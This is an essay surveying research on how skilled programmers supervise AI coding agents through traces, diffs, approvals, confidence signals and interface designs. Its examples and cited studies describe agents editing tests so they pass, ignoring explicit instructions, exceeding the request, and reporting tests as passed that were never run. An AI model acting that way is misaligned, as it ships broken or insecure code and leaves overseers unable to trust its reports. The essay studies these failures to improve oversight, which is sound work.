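Experienced programmers mostly judge a coding agent by its code changes and results. They often watch short runs on screen, but many say they rarely read the agent's reasoning, and they usually correct the agent after it finishes rather than stopping it midway. This evidence comes from observations, interviews, surveys and usage logs. None of the studies randomly assigned which programmers saw the reasoning, so they can't establish whether reading it helps programmers catch more errors.

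### Fixing real issues with an agent

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 professional developers at Microsoft use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues, such as bugs and feature requests, in sessions of about an hour. The developers worked in repositories they had already contributed to, but only three had used Cursor before.

| What the developers did | How often |
| --- | --- |
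| Followed the agent's work live | 84% of prompts |
| Read the code changes afterwards | 67% of responses that changed code |
| Read the agent's explanation afterwards | 31% of responses that changed code |
| Went back over how the agent had gathered information | 7% of responses |
| Stopped the agent early | 11% of prompts |

The 84% probably overstates how closely the developers were reading, because the researchers used the same label for following the agent's steps and for waiting while it worked. The developers were also thinking aloud in front of a researcher, with nothing else to do. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, predates Anthropic's reasoning models, so they were mostly watching searches, commands and edits rather than a long reasoning trace.

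Still, live viewing was the only check the developers made for 23% of prompts. When they checked further, they preferred the code to the agent's explanation of it. Several found the explanations too long, and one missed a documentation link in an explanation and searched the web for it. The three who had used Cursor before read explanations about half as often as the others but read code changes just as often. This could mean that people learn to skip explanations, although three people is a very small sample.

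The developers were satisfied with the result in 16 of 29 issues, not counting four they dropped for unrelated reasons. Those who gave the agent a whole issue at once succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 83% for those who divided it into steps and checked each one. One developer said he handed over whole issues only when they were self-contained. If others did the same, the step-by-step group had harder issues, and the comparison understates the benefit of working in steps. But developers who could see how to divide an issue probably also understood it better to begin with, which would make the benefit look larger than it is.

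Developers counted as successful if they would have submitted the fix, in some cases after further tests. That would include a developer who approved the altered invoicing test, so the study is better evidence about whether developers finish work than about whether they catch hidden errors.

### Familiar and unfamiliar work

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers with three to 25 years of professional experience. The developers chose their own tasks and used their usual agents. Nine worked in their own field and carefully reviewed every change. Three worked on unfamiliar tasks and didn't always review the code, but watched the agent's decisions and the program's output. Two of them refused to let the agent install extra packages, and the third used a debugger to investigate faulty code. The remaining developer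 wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the system. However, the paper elsewhere lists one of the nine as working outside their field.

Four of the 13 programmers monitored the agent's thinking as it worked, including two of the three who left the coding to the agent on unfamiliar tasks. The sample is tiny, but programmers who can't judge the code may well turn to the reasoning instead. They are also less able to tell when the reasoning is wrong.

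The developers also kept control by limiting how much the agent did at once. Two had plans of 70 steps or more, but neither let the agent carry out more than six steps at a time. The typical developer averaged 1.8 steps per prompt. Working in small batches made each change easier to review, whether or not the developers read the agent's reasoning.

Huang and colleagues also surveyed 99 experienced developers, who said they had to modify agent-generated code about half the time. The respondents were probably AI enthusiasts, because the researchers recruited through AI-related projects on GitHub and only 6% of the people contacted responded.

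### What developers say they do

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews with 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at the same company. Most had at least seven years' programming experience. The paper identifies four forms of oversight, shown here with invented examples.

| Form of oversight | In the invoicing job |
| --- | --- |
| Control in advance | A standing instruction not to change expected values without asking |
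| Planning together | An agreement to check the history of the rounding rule first |
| Monitoring during the run | The programmer sees the agent start to edit the test and stops it |
| Review afterwards | The programmer reads the changed line and questions the new total |

The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. They said they rarely monitored the agent live, and most never set out to read its thinking. This could be consistent with the 84% in the Microsoft observations, because people can watch the screen while they wait without reading the agent's reasoning. They also gave their agents small tasks, many of which finished too quickly to need monitoring. By contrast, 57% of the 203 users surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary.

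Even after a run, the interviewees rarely checked everything. They relied on four rules of thumb: the agent followed its plan, passing tests mean the code is correct, a quick skim will reveal any problems, and it's reasonable to trust the agent in areas the programmer doesn't know well.

All four practices save time, but any of them could let the invoicing error through. The work would match a plan to "correct the expected value", the tests would pass, and a one-line change would look harmless in a skim. A programmer new to the invoicing library might accept the agent's word about the rounding rule. One interviewee had shipped a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit".

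Another interviewee gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more if they agreed. This is a good check if the agents make different mistakes. If each wrongly changes the test in 10% of jobs, independently of the other, both will do so in only 1%. But if a misleading comment in the code causes the errors, both agents may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that the result is correct.

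Interviewees checked some work more carefully than other work. One read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on him to know how the code worked, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while the type of work explained only 2%, so two equally skilled programmers may supervise the same job very differently.

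Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. In the same survey, about half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or changing settings, without a close look, which wasn't significantly different from the 67% of other developers who did so. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what the agent did. These are self-reports from a mixed group, most commonly with three to five years of programming experience.

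### When programmers step in

Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked (51%). Usage logs show broadly similar problems. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. A language model labelled the episodes, some with more than one label. The examples in the table are again invented.

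| Problem | Share of episodes | In the invoicing job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | Edits a test after the programmer said to leave tests alone |
| Misread the request | 27% | Makes the test pass when the programmer wanted to know why it fails |
| Misreported its work | 23% | Reports that all tests pass after running only one |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | Rounds refunds in the wrong direction |
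| Misunderstood the project | 12% | Thinks the rounding rule has changed |
| Went beyond the request | 10% | Also rewrites the export module |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 3% | Starts the tests from the wrong folder |

In 44% of the requests that agents misread, the developer had left out something important. One developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and the agent built an endlessly scrolling page. That was a reasonable reading of the request, but the wrong one. If the agent had first explained its understanding in a sentence, the developer might have caught the mistake before it wrote any code.

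These shares describe the problems developers notice, which may differ from the problems agents cause. Developers can easily spot when an agent disobeys an instruction because they remember giving it. An agent's false belief about the rounding rule is much harder to spot, and if nobody objects, the session looks like a success. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers said it was difficult to find problems in plausible-looking code.

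Programmers mostly correct a coding agent after it has stopped. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In about 46%, they corrected its finished response, rejected it or reported a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. Tang and colleagues drew more than a quarter of their sessions from an earlier release of the same collection, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

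Users can object to an agent's work without reading its reasoning. For example, someone who runs the program and gets the wrong total already has enough evidence. The reasoning is more useful when the result looks right, but these logs provide the least information about those cases.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Claude Code asks users to approve its actions by default, but they can turn this off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rises to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

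Anthropic interprets this as users shifting, as they gain experience, from checking each action before it happens to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and the increase in interruptions counts against the idea that experienced users simply stop paying attention. But it doesn't show that their interruptions are better.

A new user can stop a bad edit by refusing to approve it. Once that user turns approvals off, stopping the same edit requires interrupting the agent, so the interruption rate can rise even if the user catches no more errors. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input. And people who continue for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start.

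Many interruptions have little to do with errors. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. If the mix of reasons were the same at every level of experience, interruptions to add context or corrections would rise with experience from about 1.6 to 2.9 per 100 turns. Nobody knows how many errors the users missed in those turns or how often they stopped good work, so the count of interruptions has the same weakness here as it did for the railway signallers.

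Results can also improve while people intervene less. Interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models could explain both changes.

Skill in the task is also different from practice with the agent. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and used a language model to rate how well each user seemed to understand the task. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of that gap seems to come from differences in the work. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation and other factors, each step up the five-point expertise scale came with about 13% more output, or roughly 63% more from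 novice to expert.

Experts also reached what Anthropic calls verified success about twice as often as novices, and they recovered more often when a session ran into trouble. However, a model rated users' expertise partly by what they asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it, so good supervision was part of what defined an expert. Verified success can also be based on passing tests, so the invoicing job could qualify even if the new total were wrong.

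### Why trace readers and non-readers aren't comparable

Usage logs can't reliably show how much reasoning traces help, because programmers choose when to read them. Interviewees in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* took unusually long runs and long conversations as signs of trouble. If such signs also prompt people to open the trace, they will read it most often in the sessions where errors are hardest to find, and a comparison with programmers who don't read it could make traces look less useful than they are.

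Reading an agent's reasoning trace can look harmful even when it helps, if programmers read it mostly in hard jobs, where they catch fewer errors. Suppose reading the trace raises the share of errors caught from 30% to 45% in hard jobs and from 70% to 85% in easy ones, and programmers read it in 80% of hard jobs and 20% of easy ones. With equal numbers of flawed hard and easy jobs, they would catch 53% of the errors when they read the trace and 62% when they didn't.

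The bias could also be in the opposite direction if the most careful programmers read more of everything. Adjusting for task difficulty would help, but logs rarely record how suspicious the programmer was. The collection built by Baumann and colleagues includes reasoning text from more than 6,600 sessions, so researchers can use it to study what agents write, but not how much of that text anyone read.

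### Long and parallel runs

Most runs are still short enough to watch. The median turn in Baumann and colleagues' Claude Code data lasted about 20 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. These figures probably understate how much work agents do unwatched, because they exclude sessions that appear automated. Anthropic's study of expertise also excludes non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity.

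Agents become harder to watch well before a run lasts an hour. Kumar and colleagues observed developers stopping the agent in 39% of responses with more than three actions, compared with 9% of shorter ones. One developer said they felt uncomfortable when they could no longer track exactly what the agent had edited and where. Working alongside the agent also caused problems when another developer started coding during a run and the agent duplicated part of the fix.

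Running several agents means watching each one less. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 31 of the 99 developers used more than one agent, most often to work on tasks in parallel. Agents can also start their own helpers, as happened in 48% of the Claude Code sessions Baumann and colleagues collected. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

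Suppose a programmer rotates between four agents, watching each for ten minutes at a time. If one agent makes a wrong assumption at a random moment, there is a 25% chance that the programmer is watching it. Otherwise, the programmer returns to that agent an average of 15 minutes later. Across both cases, the average delay is about 11 minutes, even if the programmer recognises the mistake as soon as they see it. By then, the agent may have built several other changes on the wrong assumption.

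Approvals could give the programmer regular points to check on the agent, but they also interrupt the work, and some products now automate them. Cursor has a mode in which a classifier reviews actions that need judgement and blocks about 4% of them. The company reports that only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user. Many developers would presumably welcome fewer interruptions. In the survey for *Hedwig*, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

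Programmers review long runs afterwards instead of reading the trace live. Reading live would let them stop a mistake before it spreads. Afterwards, they use the trace to find out where a particular change came from, and they need to be able to search it because few people will read an hour of reasoning from start to finish.

Habits that work for short runs may not work when a programmer returns to a run that has already finished. The developers Kumar and colleagues studied rarely reviewed how the agent had gathered its information, but they had usually just watched it do so. A programmer who returns to a finished run hasn't seen those steps, and the agent's closing report usually leaves out most of what the agent did.

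Suppose the invoicing job was part of a two-hour run that changed 60 files. A programmer who notices the new total can search the action log for the file that defines the rounding rule and the trace for "107.49". Within a minute or two, they may learn that the agent never opened the file and took the number from a comment. But they would have no reason to search unless they first noticed one changed line among 60 files.

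## What should a coding agent show a skilled user, and when?

A coding agent should probably show a skilled programmer its assumptions, its code changes and the results of checks it didn't control. It should probably also hide its full reasoning trace by default but make it easy to open. No experiment has tested this combination, and there are reasonable arguments for showing much more or much less.

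### Everything, only results, or a choice

The main reason to show the full trace is that any summary may leave out the one detail that matters. An expert who knows the codebase can skip the routine parts and stop at anything unusual.

*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) argues that agents tend to make changes that work locally but drift from the design of the whole system. As these changes accumulate, programmers' knowledge of the system goes out of date, so they become less able to notice the next bad change. The paper proposes recording the agent's reasoning and tool calls, comparing them with written design rules, and summarising them in a graph that reviewers read beside the code changes. It says reviewers should be able to reconstruct the agent's main steps themselves, and that if they can't, their understanding is slipping.

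A rough calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose a programmer knows an entire codebase, and an agent rewrites a random 2% of it each week. If the programmer learns nothing about the rewritten parts, they will know about 35% of the codebase after a year. If they come to understand half of what the agent rewrites, they will know about two-thirds. In the survey for *Hedwig*, 12 of 21 experienced users worried about losing their own understanding of the codebase, nearly as many as worried about subtle bugs.

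The paper's own example is less convincing. A web application requires all database access to go through one layer of the code. A user asks an agent to speed up the product catalogue, and the agent adds a cache that queries the database directly. The code passes its tests and runs faster. The agent's reasoning includes the plan to bypass the layer, so a reviewer who reads it can see that the bypass was deliberate. But the direct query also appears in the code changes, and a simple automated check for database calls outside that layer would catch it without anyone reading the reasoning. The paper expects only a medium benefit for professionals, and it is a proposal without a user study. Regularly reading the code changes might maintain a programmer's understanding as well as reading the reasoning would.

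Others would show less. *Vibe-GUIDE* argues that oversight depends more on making relevant information available at the right time than on exposing more of it, and cites Passi's argument that showing all of an agent's activity is infeasible. A long trace can distract people from the code or persuade them even if they don't check it, whereas a test result doesn't depend on how well the agent writes.

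The weakness of this position is that results cover only what someone thought to check. Without adding reasoning, an agent could also show how its changes affect the whole system. Sahni (2026), in *Rasoi*, gave 12 developers visual diffs to use for a week on their own codebases. These diffs show how an agent's changes affect the structure of the code, and they helped the developers see whether changes stayed within scope, notice unexpected restructuring and understand how the modified parts related to the rest. In the caching example, a visual diff would probably show a new link from the catalogue to the database.

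Sahni concludes that these tools are valuable more for making developers confident in their own evaluation than for making them trust the agent. That is a better aim, but that confidence can also rise without any improvement in accuracy, as it did in the web-agent study.

Showing detail on request seems to satisfy both sides, because much of their disagreement is about what programmers should see by default. A product can hide the full trace until a programmer clicks to open it. There is still some risk that a company will train the agent on customers' reactions to the trace. This approach also works only if people open the trace at the right times.

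### Do people ask for detail when they need it?

In the two newest drone experiments, reported in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, students could choose between the plain display and the detailed one during one block of missions. The detail opened without a wait and added little clutter, but students opened it on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Of the 161 students, 33 never opened it.

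In the first experiment, students looked at the map for six seconds, rated the mission's difficulty from 1 to 10, and then chose a display. Their ratings averaged 5.5 on missions where they chose the detail and 3.9 on the others. The stakes made little difference to their choice. Students opened the detail on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They should have opened it more often on high-risk missions, because a wrong choice there cost them more of their bonus and so made checking more worthwhile.

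Letting students choose when to see the detail did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. The detailed display itself did not significantly improve d′, the measure of this ability, in either experiment, so there was little for the choice to improve on. In the first experiment, students accepted 91% of good recommendations when they could choose, 92% when they always had the detail and 88% when they never did. With the choice, they apparently got most of the increase in acceptance while opening the detail on fewer than half of the missions, but they did not reject more of the wrong advice.

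The same paper describes an earlier drone study that compared showing detail on request with making people step through everything in a fixed order. When people could choose, they requested the detail on 68% of trials, decided faster and were about as accurate. This is a point in favour of letting people choose whether to read the detail.

Experts may choose better than these students, whose performance was still improving when the experiments ended. A programmer has a better idea of which parts of a change they can't judge, and knows without a label that a mistake in the login code is worse than one in a prototype. But difficulty is a poor guide to errors that look harmless. In the invoicing job, for example, replacing 107.50 with 107.49 doesn't seem hard.

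As with the branching diagram of an agent's run, the benefit depends heavily on whether something prompts programmers to look at the right edits. An interface could help by pointing out when the agent changed a test or never opened a file that defines the behaviour in question.

There is some evidence that such prompts work better than a passive indicator. In an experiment in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, people could inspect a road for potholes themselves or leave it to a drone. An indicator showed that the drone had become much less reliable in bad weather, but people who saw only the indicator kept relying on the drone. Those who also received a cue when they seemed to be relying on the drone too much were better at telling whether something was a pothole, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

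### Confidence signals

An agent could also show a confidence level for each edit. Three experiments tested this kind of signal, and only the one with pilots found a benefit.

| Experiment | Confidence shown | How often the advice was right | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*: 131 students, 67 with the signal | "Highly" or "somewhat" confident | 90% or 60% | No overall benefit |
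| Pharmer and colleagues, second experiment: 56 students, half with the signal | 75–80%, 70–74% or 65–69% | 100%, 73% or 59% | No detectable benefit |
| McGuirl and Sarter: 30 instructor pilots, half with the signal | A continually updated level | 89% when high, 25% when low | Fewer stalls |

The students in the drone task paid attention to the confidence labels. When the Recommender was labeled "highly" rather than "somewhat" confident, they accepted more of its good advice (91% against 87%) but rejected less of its bad advice (64% against 74%). Their d′ was about the same at both levels, so the label changed how readily they agreed but didn't help them see which recommendations were wrong. Students with the labels made the correct decision about 85% of the time, compared with 84% for students without them.

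The ship-steering students may have had too little information to judge when to trust the aid. Pharmer and colleagues lowered the aid's stated confidence as the problems became harder, but only from 80% to 65%, while its actual accuracy on turns fell from 100% to 59%. Students who saw the stated confidence followed 61% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51% for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

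In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other saw its current confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and was more likely to reverse an initial response that wasn't working.

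The pilots' expertise may have helped, but so did the confidence signal. As the drone researchers point out, low-confidence advice in the pilots' experiment was wrong three times out of four, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it. Some reported doing this, which meant they also rejected the advice when it was right. Advice that is right 60% of the time still needs checking, so a confidence label is much less useful for deciding what to do.

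The usefulness of marking a coding agent's uncertain edits depends on how well the marks predict mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits, ten of which are wrong, and marks 20 as uncertain. If eight of the wrong edits are among those 20, a programmer with limited time should start with those. If only three are, the marks are barely better than choosing 20 edits at random, which would include two wrong ones on average. A team could measure this from its own history of corrected edits before showing the marks to programmers.

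Even a good signal would probably lead programmers to look less closely at the other 80 edits, as the students did with highly confident advice. The agent also can't lower its confidence to account for a problem it never considered.

### Explaining the agent before the job

Programmers could learn how an agent works before they start, instead of reading about it during every job. The main evidence is the first ship-steering experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, in which students heard beforehand that the aid considered the rules of navigation, which generally favour turning right. In an earlier version of the task, students followed only 48% of correct advice to turn left, presumably because it seemed to break the rules. Students given the explanation followed 61%, and they also followed less of the aid's wrong advice, 68% compared with 85%.

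Good oversight requires that pattern, but the evidence for it comes from only four wrong recommendations per student and a comparison between separate experiments that can't isolate the effect of the explanation. The paper is also inconsistent about safety. Its discussion of the first experiment reports that students steered more safely than in the earlier study, but its general discussion reports no difference.

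Explaining a coding agent in advance is harder because a language model doesn't apply a fixed list of factors. Programmers might be told that the agent always checks a test's history before editing the test, but it may skip that check on any particular edit. It is safer to describe what the surrounding software enforces, such as which files the agent can read, which commands need approval and which tests run after every change. A programmer only has to read once that the agent can't see the production settings to have a reason to question any claim it makes about them.

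### Approval at each decision

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that people should take part in an agent's decisions instead of reviewing finished work. Their spreadsheet agent, PISTA, pauses when it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, it explains the step and shows the formula and cells involved. The user can ask a question, correct that step or try an alternative on a separate branch.

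Twelve graduate students and four financial analysts used PISTA for one task and an ordinary agent for another. The ordinary agent made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

| | Ordinary agent | PISTA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of task requirements met | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Issues found per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Points in participants' explanations of the agent's work | 2.94 | 4.38 |
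| Average length of a prompt | 28 words | 13 words |

The gain in understanding is the clearest benefit for oversight. It fits the result from the Army pilots, who understood the situation better when they decided on each handoff. But PISTA users had just read an explanation of every step, so some of the difference may come from remembering those explanations. The gain in errors found is much less certain. PISTA users found about one extra issue in every three sessions, which could easily be chance with 16 people, and the count includes issues that the tool pointed out.

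Participants also trusted PISTA more. One said that they therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Sabouri and colleagues see this trust as well founded because participants had watched the work develop. But participants met nearly the same share of requirements with either agent, so the trust might equally lead people to check less without having caught more mistakes.

The study doesn't report how long the tasks took, although it warns that participation can become so demanding that it defeats the purpose of having an agent. Suppose a coding agent needs 20 minutes for a job and pauses 12 times for a decision. If each decision takes the programmer a minute, the decisions take 12 minutes in total. If the programmer is also busy with other work and takes three minutes to notice each pause, the job takes 68 minutes. Many programmers would start approving actions without reading them,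 as surveyed developers already do for some kinds of action.

The agent therefore has to choose carefully when to pause. People who tried an early version of PISTA found very small steps verbose and disruptive, and very large ones hard to check. A coding agent that paused at every edit would be verbose and disruptive too. It could instead pause before decisions that are hard to undo or that many later edits depend on, such as changing the database structure or what a test expects.

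Making mistakes easier to undo would reduce the need for approvals. Experienced users interviewed for *From Watching to Steering* complained that when an agent went wrong, letting it continue could spread the error, while restarting threw away good work. The paper's tool lets users return to an earlier step, correct the agent, and continue from there. One user went back to just before an agent began building an application and told it to settle the design details first. A similar feature in PISTA was that tool's most popular, used by 15 of 16 participants.

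### A login test and a timing bug

An invented example shows how much the choice of display can matter. A company's security policy requires its web application to lock an account after five wrong passwords, but the settings file wrongly sets the limit to ten. A test that enters five wrong passwords fails because the account doesn't lock. The agent finds the limit of ten in the settings file, decides that the test is out of date, and changes it to enter ten.

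While working on the login code, the agent tidies the function that counts wrong passwords. The old version added one to the count in a single database operation. The new version reads the count, adds one and writes the result back. If two attempts arrive together when the count is four, both read four and write five, so the application counts only one. An attacker who sends many guesses at once can therefore make far more than the limit allows. The agent never mentions this flaw because it never considers simultaneous attempts.

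| Display | The changed test | The timing bug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full trace | Reveals, several paragraphs in, that the agent trusted the settings file over the test | Mentions tidying the counter, but not simultaneous attempts |
| Trace summary | "Updated an outdated lockout test", with no reason to doubt it | Reveals nothing |
| List of assumptions | "The limit of ten is intended", which the programmer can check against the policy | Reveals nothing, because the agent doesn't know that it is making an assumption |
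| Code changes | Five becomes ten | One database operation becomes a read and a write, which a programmer who knows this kind of bug may notice |
| Independent test | Fails if its author works from the security policy | Usually fails if it sends many attempts at once, and passes if it sends them one by one |

For the changed test, the list of assumptions gives the programmer, in one line, the information they need from the trace. This advantage may not hold in practice, because the similar display in the web-agent study didn't help people catch more errors. The agent also has to identify the limit as an assumption. If it treats the settings file as fact, the list may omit the limit, while the trace would probably still mention the file.

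Nothing the agent writes is enough to catch the timing bug, so the programmer has to find it in the code changes or get evidence from elsewhere. The independent test is the strongest check here, but only if its author thinks to test simultaneous attempts. It also has to run more than once, because the attempts won't collide every time. If the bug shows up in 30% of runs, a single run will miss it 70% of the time, but ten runs will all miss it only about 3% of the time.

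A colleague or a second agent should write the independent test from the policy, without seeing the first agent's reasoning or code. If the first agent writes another test after reading the settings file, it will probably use ten attempts again. The interface could also prompt the agent with a fixed question whenever it changes stored data, such as what happens if two requests arrive together. The agent might answer wrongly, but the programmer would still see the question.

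### Matching the display to the stage of work

During review, the programmer doesn't know whether anything is wrong, so the most useful displays make problems visible without much reading. About a third of the claims in the closing reports analysed in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* were about outcomes, such as passing tests. The paper suggests linking each of these claims to the action that verified it and marking any with no such action in the log. This would expose an agent that reported passing tests without running any. In the login example, the link would lead to a real test run, but the agent had edited the test beforehand, so the display should also show that edit.

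After a failure, the programmer knows there is a problem to find, so a long record is more likely to be worth reading. This is also when the branching diagram in *From Watching to Steering* should help most. Users interviewed for that paper said that ordinary logs show symptoms, such as a failed command, but not their causes. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) addresses this by turning raw records of failed runs into structured explanations, which did better in a human evaluation than explanations from a general-purpose language model.

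In the table below, "direct" means researchers gave people a similar display and measured something close to its purpose. "Inference" means the choice is based on related evidence or reasoning about the task.

| Stage | What to show | Basis | Main support or gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | What the agent can access and which checks always run | Inference | Advance explanation seemed to help students steering ships, but the comparison was between experiments |
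| Planning | A short, editable list of requirements and assumptions | Inference | PISTA included one, but nobody tested it separately |
| Running | The current step in one line, with the full trace closed but available | Inference | Students who chose when to see detail were about as accurate as those who always saw it |
| Running | A pause before decisions that are hard to undo | Direct for understanding, inference for catching errors | Spreadsheet users explained the agent's work better, with no clear gain in results |
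| Running | Confidence, if the agent's doubts reliably pick out its mistakes | Direct for pilots, inference for programmers | Weaker signals didn't help students |
| Review | Code changes, with edited tests marked | Inference | The agent's own account can omit a bug entirely |
| Review | A picture of structural changes | Direct for seeing scope, inference for catching errors | Twelve developers used one for a week |
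| Review | Results of independent tests | Inference | Programmers fixed most silent defects once they had evidence that could reveal them |
| Review | Claims linked to the actions that verified them | Inference | Some agents report tests that they never ran |
| Investigation | A diagram of the agent's actions, with failures marked | Direct | People answered more questions about real runs correctly, and faster |
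| Investigation | The full trace, with search | Inference | It may contain a wrong assumption or an abandoned doubt that the log doesn't show |
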